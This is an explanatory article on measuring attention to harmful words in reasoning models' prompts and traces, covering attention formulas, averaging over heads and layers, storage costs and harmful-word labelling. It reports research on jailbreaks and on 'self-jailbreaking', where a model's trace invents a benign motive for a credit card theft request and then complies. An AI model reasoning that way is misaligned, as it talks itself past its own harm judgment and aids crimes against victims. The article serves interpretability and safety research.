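# Measuring attention to harmful words in prompts and in reasoning traces

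## What is being compared when attention to harmful words is measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before its final answer, so by the time it reaches the answer it has two bodies of text to draw on: the user's request and its own working. Either can contain harmful words, such as the name of a crime or a weapon. (Deciding which words count is a problem of its own.)

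Researchers can use attention to study how much the prompt and the reasoning trace each matter to a refusal or a harmful answer. Attention is the part of the model that brings information from earlier text to the point the model is currently processing. It does this with numerical weights, which anyone with access to the model's internals can read. Researchers add up the weights on harmful words in the prompt and in the reasoning trace, then compare the two totals.

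A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, using a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two reasoning models that anyone can download, lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A common word may be one token and a rare one several, so attention to a "word" may already be a sum over tokens.

### How one head computes attention weights

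The calculation comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head, one unit of the attention mechanism, turns each token's vector into three shorter ones, called the query, key and value. To process a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may attend to. Good matches get large weights, which determine how much of each token's value the head passes on.

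For query token $i$ and a token $j$ that receives attention, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries, offsets the tendency of longer vectors to produce larger dot products, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would hamper training. The softmax then takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because the model masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero.

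In this example, the text is "steal the card", each word is one token, and the vectors are invented and have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The query token is "card", and its query vector is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
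| card | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The head computes its result for "card" by adding 0.67 times the value of "steal", 0.09 times the value of "the" and 0.24 times the value of "card", then applying one more learned transformation. Two thirds of the head's attention for "card" therefore falls on "steal", the only word in the phrase that most people would call harmful.

Each weight is a share, so it depends on everything else the head can attend to. If we added a word before "card" that scored as high as "card" does, the weight on "steal" would fall from 0.67 to 0.53, although nothing about "steal" had changed. This will be a problem when we compare a text one sentence long with one that runs to pages.

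In some models, the weights don't sum to 1. Each head in the gpt-oss models has a learned extra term in the denominator, which lets the head attend to nothing. If that term added 1 to the denominator in the example, the three weights would sum to about 0.92.

### Layers, heads and the running state

A model computes many sets of attention weights for each token, because it has many layers and each attention layer has several heads that compute their own weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, so a single query token has 2,304 separate sets of attention weights. "The attention from this token to that one" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how to combine them.

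What ties the layers together is a running state: one vector per token, which starts as the token's own representation and to which each layer adds its results. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly condensed, the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}_i^{l,h} + \text{FFN}_i^{l}$$

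The middle term is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads. The last term is the output of the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's state independently of the others. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's state into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as reading from the running state of one token and writing to that of another, and points out that which token a head reads from is separable from what it copies. The attention weight records only which token the head reads from. Above the first layer, a token's running state can also hold information about other tokens, so a head in a late layer that puts a large weight on "card" may be fetching something that an earlier head moved there from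 "steal".

### Prompt, reasoning trace and answer

The prompt always comes first, followed by the reasoning trace and then the answer. Special control tokens mark where the trace begins and ends, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) uses them to split each output into a thinking trace and a final response. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the text into more segments. It counts the token that opens the whole sequence and the two markers around the reasoning separately, so that attention to them does not inflate the figure for the prompt or the trace.

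Since a token can attend only to itself and to what came before, the order settles who can attend to whom. Prompt tokens never attend to the trace, which does not exist yet when the model reads them. Trace tokens can attend to the prompt and to earlier parts of the trace. Answer tokens can attend to all of it, including the part of the answer already on the page. (The very first token of the answer is a special case. The model predicts it from the state of the token just before it, usually a control token, so a study of how an answer *begins* has to take that token as its query token.)

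The prompt can influence the answer in two ways. An answer token may attend to the prompt directly, or it may attend to trace tokens whose hidden states already carry information from the prompt. In the second case, the answer token's attention weights count as attention to the trace, even though the information came from the prompt.

In many current models, an answer token cannot attend to all of the earlier text in every layer. In gpt-oss, every other layer limits attention to a window of 128 tokens. After a trace of 500 tokens, the first answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt in those layers, which lowers the prompt's share in an average over all layers, whatever words the prompt contains. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that go further. In sparse attention, each query token attends to only a selection of earlier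 tokens. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, from which the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens, so such a layer has no softmax weights on particular words to add up. Many models mix several kinds of layer. Tan and colleagues still find that explicit retrieval of tokens keeps a lasting role in the high-performing open-weight models they compared, so attention to harmful words can still be measured in those models, though often not in every layer.

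OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning traces of past turns in a conversation before the next turn. A measurement on a later turn then covers only the newest trace.

As for the outcome, three words recur:

- A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request.
- Compliance is an answer in which the model carries it out.
- A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a request that its safety training should have led it to refuse.

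All three concern the final answer. Ri and colleagues, for instance, label only the final response, so "I can't help with that" counts as a refusal even if the trace before it is full of harmful words. Four automatic classifiers vote on each response, and at least three must agree for it to count as a refusal.

### Why the reasoning needs its own measurement

Attention to harmful words needs to be measured separately in the prompt and in the reasoning trace, because the trace can repeat the prompt, question what it asks for, or add things that were not in it.

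*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces into 16 roles, which include noting a risk without settling what to do about it, assigning the user a benign motive, and supplying harmful technical detail. About 69% of the sentences fell into harmful roles and 8.5% into roles that resist the request. These proportions can't be assumed to hold for ordinary traces, because Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces that an earlier dataset had rated harmful or partly harmful. A language model also did nearly all the labelling, after people had labelled 691 sentences. Kakkar and colleagues also observe that the same sentence, with the same harmful words, can play opposite roles depending on what follows. A remark that something is illegal counts as caution if a refusal follows, and as an empty disclaimer if harmful help follows.

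*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) gives the clearest example of reasoning that adds something that wasn't in the prompt. The paper studies models that were given extra training on harmless mathematics or code to improve their reasoning. In one example, the user asks for a strategy to steal customers' credit card information from a shop. The trace first restates the request and calls credit card theft a serious crime. It then suggests that the user may be a security professional who wants to test defences, although nothing in the prompt hints at this, and the model goes on to comply.

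Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because no user attempted a jailbreak. They tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers was under 5% before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% afterwards. Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in the traces for about 20% to 60% of those harmful answers. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace still correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

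Yong and Bach tested whether self-jailbreaking sentences affect a model's decision or merely accompany one it has already reached. On 102 hand-checked cases from one 7-billion-parameter model, they had the model rewrite each such sentence until it no longer excused the request, and left all the text before it unchanged. They then compared two internal scores, one that tracks compliance and one that tracks how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either score. That is decent evidence that the original sentences changed the model's internal state, though the comparison did not measure final answers. A separate test came closer to measuring them. When Yong and Bach raised the harmfulness score again right after a self-jailbreaking sentence,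 the model refused more often.

Two other results suggest that the reasoning trace may not fully explain why the model complies. The trained model's compliance score was already high at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data made the model refuse over 95% of the time on safety benchmarks, yet about 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking in the trace.

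The credit card case is a problem for a measure built on harmful words. The harmful words in the trace are mostly in the sentences that restate the request or object to it. The sentence that supplies the excuse, about a security professional testing defences, contains no word that would be on an ordinary list of harmful words.

### Three meanings of "attribution"

When someone attributes a harmful answer to the prompt or to the reasoning, they may be answering any of three questions.

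Measuring where attention falls means comparing how much of the answer tokens' attention weight goes to harmful words in the prompt with how much goes to harmful words in the trace. In the credit card case, most of the weight on harmful words might fall on the restated request in the trace.

To test which text caused an output, one can change the text and see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest version, which is to remove a token and measure how much the probability of the model's output changes. If it does not change, the token had no influence by this test. In the credit card case, one would delete or rewrite the sentence about the security professional and see whether the model still complies.

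Reading the text in order shows where the harmful idea first appeared, and the sentence labels of Kakkar and colleagues make roughly this possible on a large scale. The idea of theft first appeared in the prompt, while the excuse first appeared in the trace.

So one output can have three different, equally correct attributions. Attention weights directly measure only where attention falls. They don't show where an idea first appeared, because a head can put as much weight on a repetition as on the original. They are at best indirect evidence of what changed the output, since a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens attend heavily to the reasoning, but they did not treat this as proof that the answer depended on it. They went on to alter the model's internal values at key reasoning tokens to see whether the answer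 would change.

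## How are attention weights turned into a score for each word?

Suppose a model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer writes a 300-token answer to a prompt that contains the token "steal". Each head in each layer gives "steal" one weight for every answer token, which makes 345,600 weights. Researchers usually average them into a single score. If a word consists of several tokens, they add up the scores of its tokens.

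### From the finished text to a score for each token

The researcher first lets the model answer and records the full sequence: the prompt, the reasoning trace, the answer and the control tokens between them. Saving the tokens is safer than saving the plain text, because tokenizing the text again may split a word differently from how the model generated it.

The researcher then runs the recorded sequence through the model again in one pass, without generating new tokens. Because no token can attend to later ones, the model computes the same weights as it did when generating the text, apart from small rounding differences. Each attention head produces a square table of weights, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. To measure attention from the answer, the researcher keeps only the answer tokens' rows.

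Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, average these rows over answer tokens, layers and heads. With symbols that match the earlier formulas, the score of token $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{(m-1)\,L\,H} \sum_{t=2}^{m} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{tk}^{l,h}$$

where

- $k$ is a token of the prompt or the reasoning trace
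- $t$ is the position of a token in the answer, which has $m$ tokens
- $l$ is one of the model's $L$ layers
- $h$ is one of the $H$ heads in a layer
- $a_{tk}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that answer token $t$ puts on token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$.

This invented example has three answer tokens, two layers and two heads per layer. The numbers are the attention weights on "steal". The sum starts at the second answer token, so it includes only two rows.

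| Query token | Layer 1, head 1 | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token 2 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answer token 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The eight weights add up to 0.16, so the score of "steal" is 0.16 / 8 = 0.02. The order of averaging doesn't change the score. Zhang and colleagues, for example, average over the answer tokens first and then over layers and heads.

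Each row of softmax weights sums to 1, so the scores of all tokens in the sequence, including those in the answer, also sum to 1. In a sequence of 4,000 tokens, the average score is 0.00025, and a score of 0.02 would be very high.

Lin and colleagues leave out the first answer token because of the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. I don't think this helps much. The formula scores only the prompt and the trace, so it already excludes attention to answer tokens. Leaving out $t=1$ removes one row of 300, and the weight on a sink at the start of the sequence is unchanged in the other rows.

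Researchers must also choose which row to use for each answer token. In the formula, row $t$ is the row of answer token $t$ itself, which the model processes to predict token $t+1$. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead uses the weights from when the model generates token $t$, which are in the row of the previous token. Over a long answer, the two averages share nearly all their rows, but for a single answer token the two conventions give different measurements.

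### From tokens to words

Rare words, including many names of drugs and chemicals, tend to consist of several tokens. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, faced the same problem when they studied BERT, an early transformer. About 8% of the words in their data consisted of more than one token. They used one rule for the word that receives attention and another for the word that gives it:

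- For attention *to* a word, add up the weights on its tokens.
- For attention *from* a word, take the mean over the rows of its tokens.

A word's score should be the sum of its tokens' scores. If a word has three tokens with scores of 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002, the sum is 0.016, which means the word received 1.6% of the answer's attention. Using the mean, 0.0053, would leave out the remaining 0.0107, and the scores of all words would no longer add up to 1. Lin and colleagues also use the sum.

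The mean is also right for the attention the word gives, for the same reason. Each of its three tokens has a row of weights that sums to 1, so adding the rows would bring the word's total to 3.

The formula for $A_k$ averages directly over answer tokens instead of applying this second rule, so a word with more tokens counts more. Suppose the answer has one word of three tokens that each put 0.03 of their attention on "steal", and another word of one token that puts 0.01 on it. The average over tokens is 0.025, while the average over words is 0.020. The gap is small unless the words with more tokens also attend most to harmful words, which is quite possible when the answer repeats a technical term from the prompt.

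Some researchers use one token to represent the whole word. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses the first token's vector to represent each word. Applying the same rule to the attention weights in our example would give a score of 0.010. The rule suits BERT, which processes text in both directions, so the first token's vector can carry information about the rest of the word. In a model that writes from left to right, the first token can't attend to the later ones, so if one token had to represent the word, the last would be a better choice.

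However, summing the weights favors words with more tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, a word with three tokens would score three times as much as a word with one. So if harmful words have more tokens on average than harmless ones, they'll score higher even when the model attends equally to every token. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of tokens per word in the two groups.

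### Choosing the query token

So far, the query tokens have been all the answer tokens. A researcher could instead use a single query token at one of the turning points of the text.

| Query token | Earlier text it can attend to | What the model predicts from it |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The prompt | The start of the trace |
| End of the reasoning | The prompt and the trace | The first answer token |
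| First answer token | The prompt and the trace | The second answer token |
| All answer tokens | The prompt, the trace and the answer so far | The rest of the answer |

The last prompt token can't attend to the trace, so it is useful only for studying how the model processes the request before it starts to reason. Yong and Bach found a high compliance score at this point. The term "last prompt token" is also ambiguous because chat formats add control tokens after the user's text. It can mean the last token of the user's text or the last control token before the trace.

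In a study of how an answer begins, the query token is the one at the end of the reasoning, usually the trace's closing marker or a line break after it. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens attend very little to the markers, and concluded that the markers probably separate the segments rather than store a summary. This finding covers only the attention that markers receive, so it doesn't show what a marker attends to when it is the query token.

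How much we learn from the first answer token depends on what it is. If the answer opens with "Sorry", the refusal has already begun, and the token's attention row describes what comes after. If it opens with "I", the answer could still become "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to". Either way, the researcher has only one row per head, so one odd token can dominate the result.

Averaging over all answer tokens gives a steadier number, but it mostly measures attention that comes too late to affect whether the model complies. In a compliant answer, the model's attention to "steal" at the hundredth token may help it stay on the subject, but by then it has long been complying.

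Answer length can also distort the scores. A refusal may take 30 tokens and a compliant answer 800. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens attend more to the answer itself than to the trace. A longer answer has more of its own text to attend to, so the scores of words in the prompt and the trace may well fall as the answer grows. "Steal" could then score lower in compliant answers only because they are longer. One remedy is to compute every score from the same number of answer tokens, for instance the first 30.

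A score can also cover more than one token but less than the whole answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences and compute a score for each sentence, which would let a study score an opening disclaimer separately from the instructions that follow it.

### How attention moves during the answer

An average over all answer tokens would be less of a problem if they all attended to the same parts of the trace. They don't, at least in mathematics. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied three open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For each answer token they computed the average position in the trace on which its attention falls, which they call the attention centroid:

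$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde{a}_{tj}, \qquad \tilde{a}_{tj} = \frac{a_{tj}}{\sum_{n=1}^{T} a_{tn}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $j$ is a position in it, and $a_{tj}$ is the weight from answer token $t$ to trace token $j$. The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A centroid near 0 means the answer token attends mostly to the beginning of the trace, and one near 1 means mostly to the end. The formula divides by the total attention on the trace, so the centroid doesn't measure how much attention the trace gets compared with the prompt.

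Suppose a trace has four tokens, at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An early answer token divides its attention to the trace into shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which gives a centroid of 0.375. A late answer token has the same shares in reverse order and a centroid of 0.875. Averaging the two rows gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which looks like fairly even attention to the whole trace, even though each token attended mostly to one end.

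Chen and colleagues found that in correct solutions, the centroid moves steadily from the beginning of the trace to the end as the answer proceeds. Answer tokens also repeatedly attend to a few key places, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. The forward movement remained visible when they averaged the attention maps of 100 correct solutions per model. It was less regular on MATH-500, which has harder problems and longer traces.

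Three people then judged 200 randomly chosen solutions from one of the models and agreed on 197. Among these, the pattern appeared in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones. In a second sample, it appeared in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones.

The association is strong, but the evidence that the pattern helps produce correct answers is weaker. Chen and colleagues took the model's internal states in correct solutions that scored well on their measures, subtracted those in incorrect solutions that scored badly, and added the difference to the model's states while it worked. In the best case on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.4%. The same technique without their selection of solutions reached 87.5%, so the selection added 0.9 percentage points.

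Chen and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold outside quantitative problems. An answer to a maths problem usually restates the trace's solution step by step, so it makes sense that attention moves through the trace as the answer proceeds. Attention might move the same way when a compliant answer writes out a plan from the trace. A two-sentence refusal has no solution or plan to restate, so I doubt its attention would move as steadily.

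If attention moves forward through the trace during compliant answers, a harmful word's score depends on its position in the trace and on which part of the answer we measure. Traces often begin by restating the request. If we measured only the first 30 answer tokens, harmful words in that restatement would score high and those near the end of the trace would score low. Reporting separate scores for the beginning, middle and end of the answer would show this.

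Another of Chen and colleagues' measures works much like a score for harmful words. They add up the attention that each trace token receives from the whole answer, keep the 10% of tokens with the highest totals, and compute what fraction of that attention falls on steps that other language models have labelled as good or bad. A related measure counts only the attention from the key answer tokens, such as the final number. A study of harmful answers could similarly count only the attention from tokens that carry the harmful content.

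### Choosing layers and heads

Averaging over heads discards even more information than averaging over answer tokens. If one head puts a weight of 0.40 on "steal" and another puts 0.00, the average is 0.20, the same as if both had put 0.20 on it. In the first case a single head may specialise in finding the word, but the average doesn't show this.

Averaging over 1,152 heads can hide a word that only one head attends to. If one head gives "steal" a weight of 0.40 and the others give it zero, its average is 0.00035. The average token in a sequence of 4,000 scores 0.00025, so "steal" would hardly stand out.

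A plain average over attention heads gives every head the same weight, even though heads specialise. Among BERT's 144 heads, Clark and colleagues found one in which the direct object of a sentence attends most to its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a guess based on distance alone. The best single head for all grammatical relations together reached only 34.5%. They also found heads in the lower layers that spread their attention very broadly, typically putting at most 10% on any one word.

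Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was simplifying an algebraic expression, and its trace suddenly included the false claim that the constant term was zero. When they averaged over all heads, the attention behind this claim fell mainly on nearby words and did not explain the error. But one head in layer 16 attended strongly to an earlier remark that a *different* term was zero and could be ignored, giving it about five times as much attention as the average over heads. They picked this single example for illustration, but it shows how averaging over heads can hide a plausible source of an error.

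Averaging over layers has a similar weakness. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) average attention over all layers and heads to study models that drive cars. They point out that this treats every layer equally, although layers encode different levels of abstraction. In gpt-oss, half the layers have an attention window too short to reach a distant prompt, so a prompt word that scores 0.02 in the other layers scores only 0.01 overall.

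Selecting only the layers and heads that matter is difficult because researchers disagree about which they are. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Zhang and colleagues found the heads with the most attention to the trace mainly in layers 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues illustrated their pattern with layer 22 of the same model. Both choices are defensible because the two groups were looking for different things, but a score for harmful words could differ depending on which layers are used.

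Selecting heads also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. If none of the 1,152 heads had anything to do with refusal, about 58 would still separate refusals from compliant answers at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers who pick the heads that best separate them must therefore test those heads on new conversations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have the most careful solution I know of. They keep one number per head, and learn from experiments how much each head should count. The score of a piece of text $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, is

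$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_s^{\,l,h}$$

where $\bar{a}_s^{\,l,h}$ is the attention that $s$ receives in one head, summed over its tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ sets how much that head counts. If every coefficient equals $1/(LH)$, the formula turns back into the plain average.

To learn the coefficients, they blocked the model's attention to random parts of the text in 2,000 examples, 32 times per example. Each part had a 50% chance of being blocked each time. They recorded how much the probability of the original response changed and fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these changes. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 ordinary passes through the model, but is needed only once per model.

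In tests on new examples, the plain average was quite bad at predicting the effect of removing text for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, while the learned coefficients did about as well as methods that run many removal experiments for each response. The learned coefficients also beat the plain average on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, where the scores covered both the trace and any supplied context. Coefficients learned from a general set of examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

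This makes me doubt plain averages on models where nobody has checked them. But the tests used summaries, factual questions and opinion questions, so the same coefficients may not work for refusals. The heads that help a model copy a date from a document may not be the ones that matter when it declines a request.

### Getting and storing the weights

Most models run on software that never stores the full table of attention weights. The best-known example is FlashAttention. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains that FlashAttention processes the keys and values in blocks and keeps only two running statistics per query token, the highest score so far and the sum of the exponentials. These are enough to compute the correct weighted sum of the values.

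The result is exact, so a researcher can switch to slower software for the measurement without changing the model. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, rates two other exact methods, PagedAttention and Ring Attention, as just as interpretable as full attention. That rating is fair mathematically, but the researcher still needs software that returns the weights.

There are several ways to get them:

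- Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute the weights they need from the model's hidden states, which contain everything required for the queries and keys. On an 8-billion-parameter model this took less than half the time of one ordinary pass.
- *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which traces reasoning about images, uses standard attention in the layers it measures and FlashAttention in the rest.
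- *OrigaMI* (2026) replaces FlashAttention with a version that also outputs every weight above a chosen threshold.

The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because it can lower a word's score. Suppose a head gives the three tokens of a word weights of 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002, and the threshold is 0.005. The output then contains only the first weight, so the word scores 0.010 instead of 0.016. Most weights in long texts are tiny, so the output could omit much of the attention to harmful words.

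Storage is the next obstacle. For a sequence of 4,000 tokens and a model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer, at 2 bytes per weight, the full tables take

$$4{,}000 \times 4{,}000 \times 36 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 37 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or about 37 GB for one conversation. (Almost half of that is zeros, because tokens can't attend to later ones.) The rows of 300 answer tokens take about 2.8 GB. With a trace ten times as long, the full tables would need about 3.7 terabytes and the 300 rows about 28 GB.

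A researcher who wants only averages can add up the weights as the model computes them and discard the rows. Storing one average per token and head takes about 9 MB for the 4,000-token conversation, and the researcher can still choose layers and heads later. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* similarly saves memory by combining the weights of each reasoning step as soon as the step is complete.

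It also stores the weights as 16-bit numbers, with negligible loss of accuracy, but the running totals need more precision. If we add 345,600 weights of 0.00025 one by one in the standard 16-bit format, the total gets stuck at 1 instead of reaching about 86, because each new weight is too small to change it.

Outside researchers can't compute these scores for closed models, which are offered only as an online service. The companies return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights, and several show only a summary of the reasoning trace. Measurements of attention to harmful words therefore come from open models, and we don't know whether they hold for closed ones.

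Even some open models don't have softmax weights in every layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use linear attention in three layers out of four, so only a quarter of their layers have softmax weights. For these models, $L$ in the formula for $A_k$ should count only the softmax layers. The score leaves out any information about a harmful word that reaches the answer through the linear attention layers.

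## Which words count as harmful?

Once every word has a score, someone has to decide which scores to add up. Attention weights don't mark words as harmful, so that decision has to come from a fixed word list, a language model, human annotators, or a rule that every word in the request counts. These methods can disagree widely. The table shows what each might mark in an invented 14-word request, "My neighbour is away this week, so tell me how to steal his bike".

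| Method | Words it might mark | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word list | steal | 1 |
| Language model that extracts phrases | steal his bike | 3 |
| Human annotator | neighbour is away, steal his bike | 6 |
| Whole request | all of them | 14 |

The more words a method marks, the more attention falls on marked words, even if the model has no preference for them.

### Word lists and language models

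A word list takes little computation, and other researchers can repeat the measurement exactly. It catches explicit terms but ignores context. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of toxic language in programmers' comments on each other's code, gives the example of "kill", which is a threat in "I will kill you" but harmless in an instruction to kill a process (stop a program). The study's word list reached an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the fraction of marked words that are harmful, with recall, the fraction of harmful words that the method finds. In these comments, the list wrongly marked fewer harmless words than trained models did, but it can't find a toxic word that isn't on it.

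If researchers built the list from words that make models refuse, and then found that attention to those words goes with refusals, the result would partly reflect how they chose the words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that small open models sometimes decline harmless requests because of a single word, and recommends that safety evaluations control for vocabulary.

A language model can recognise a harmful phrase that no predefined list contains. *Head Pursuit* (2025), a study of specialised attention heads, gives a small Llama model a harmful response and asks it to list the words that make the response harmful. But the model's list doesn't show which occurrence of a word is meant. If "kill" appears twice, once as a threat and once about a computer process, the researcher still has to decide which one to count. Lin and colleagues combine a dictionary of seven risk categories with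 a language model.

Language models also make many mistakes at this task. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, compared several with human labels on toxic comments:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| SpanBERT, trained on labelled examples | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Nearly half the words GPT-4o marked as toxic were not toxic, and Claude missed more than half of the toxic words. SpanBERT, a much smaller and older model, did best because it was trained on examples of the task. Today's models may well do better than GPT-4o and Claude did here.

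The instructions also affect which words a model marks. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark factual and stylistic errors in short texts. Without detailed guidelines, the F1 score of Llama 3.3 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. When they asked the model to reason first, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, because it tended to drop an error after producing an argument against marking it.

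In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried two less direct methods on harmful responses. The first compares a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marks the tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between the two. The second asks GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marks the deleted words. Li and colleagues checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable. The prompt may partly explain the second method's failure, since one of its examples deletes the word "request" from "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

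### Human annotators

Human annotators can use context and background knowledge, so they may see that "my neighbour is away" matters to the theft, while a word list can't. But annotators often disagree about where the harm begins and ends. In the study by Atil and colleagues, three trained annotators' agreement on toxic spans was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In 33% of the cases with a marked span, the span was the entire sentence.

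Some toxic texts contain no harmful word to mark. In the two datasets used by *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), 6.1% and 1.8% of the toxic texts had no marked words, either because the annotators couldn't agree on any or because they agreed that the text was toxic without containing a toxic word. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) also found that annotators of the first dataset had marked some harmless words and missed some toxic ones.

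Agreement can be much higher. *MUTEX* (2026), which covers toxic text in Urdu, reports agreement of 0.82 for word-by-word labels. Narrow instructions may help. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024), for example, tells annotators to mark the "minimum necessary span" and to skip ambiguous sentences. Skipping them gives cleaner labels but removes the cases where the methods are most likely to differ.

All of these datasets consist mainly of insults and hate speech in short texts. A reasoning trace that plans a theft is longer and may contain no insults, so it isn't clear that annotators would agree on it as closely.

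### Marking the whole request

If a request as a whole is harmful, a researcher can count all of its words as harmful instead of judging them one by one. This includes "my neighbour is away", but it also marks a lot of harmless text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) has a language model remove the harmful content from a request and keep the harmless parts, then checks that GPT-4o will answer what remains. Our example might become "My neighbour is away this week, so tell me how to look after his bike", which keeps most of the original words.

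If we mark every word in the prompt as harmful, we also can't measure whether the model attends more to harmful words than to other words, because all attention to the prompt counts as attention to harmful words. The rule doesn't work for the trace either, because the trace can contain objections and harmless remarks as well as plans.

Li and colleagues chose to judge harm by sentence, a middle ground between judging single words and whole texts. A language model labels each sentence of a response as harmful or harmless, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, this rule marks 32.8% of all words as harmful. A detector trained on these labels did better than detectors trained on labels from the two rejected methods. However, the comparison tested how well the detectors classified whole responses, so it doesn't show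 that the rule picks the right words.

This rule would be a poor choice for comparing refusals with compliant answers because it treats every word in a harmless response as harmless. A reasoning trace that soundly rejects a request would count as having no harmful words, even if it named the crime many times.

### Why reasoning traces are harder to mark

A harmful prompt usually asks for what it mentions. A trace may mention the same thing in order to reject it, as in this invented pair:

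- "Stealing a bike is a crime, so I should refuse."
- "Stealing a bike is a crime, but I can explain how to do it."

Both sentences contain "stealing" and "crime", so a word list marks the same words in each. Attention to those words could reflect caution in the first and compliance in the second.

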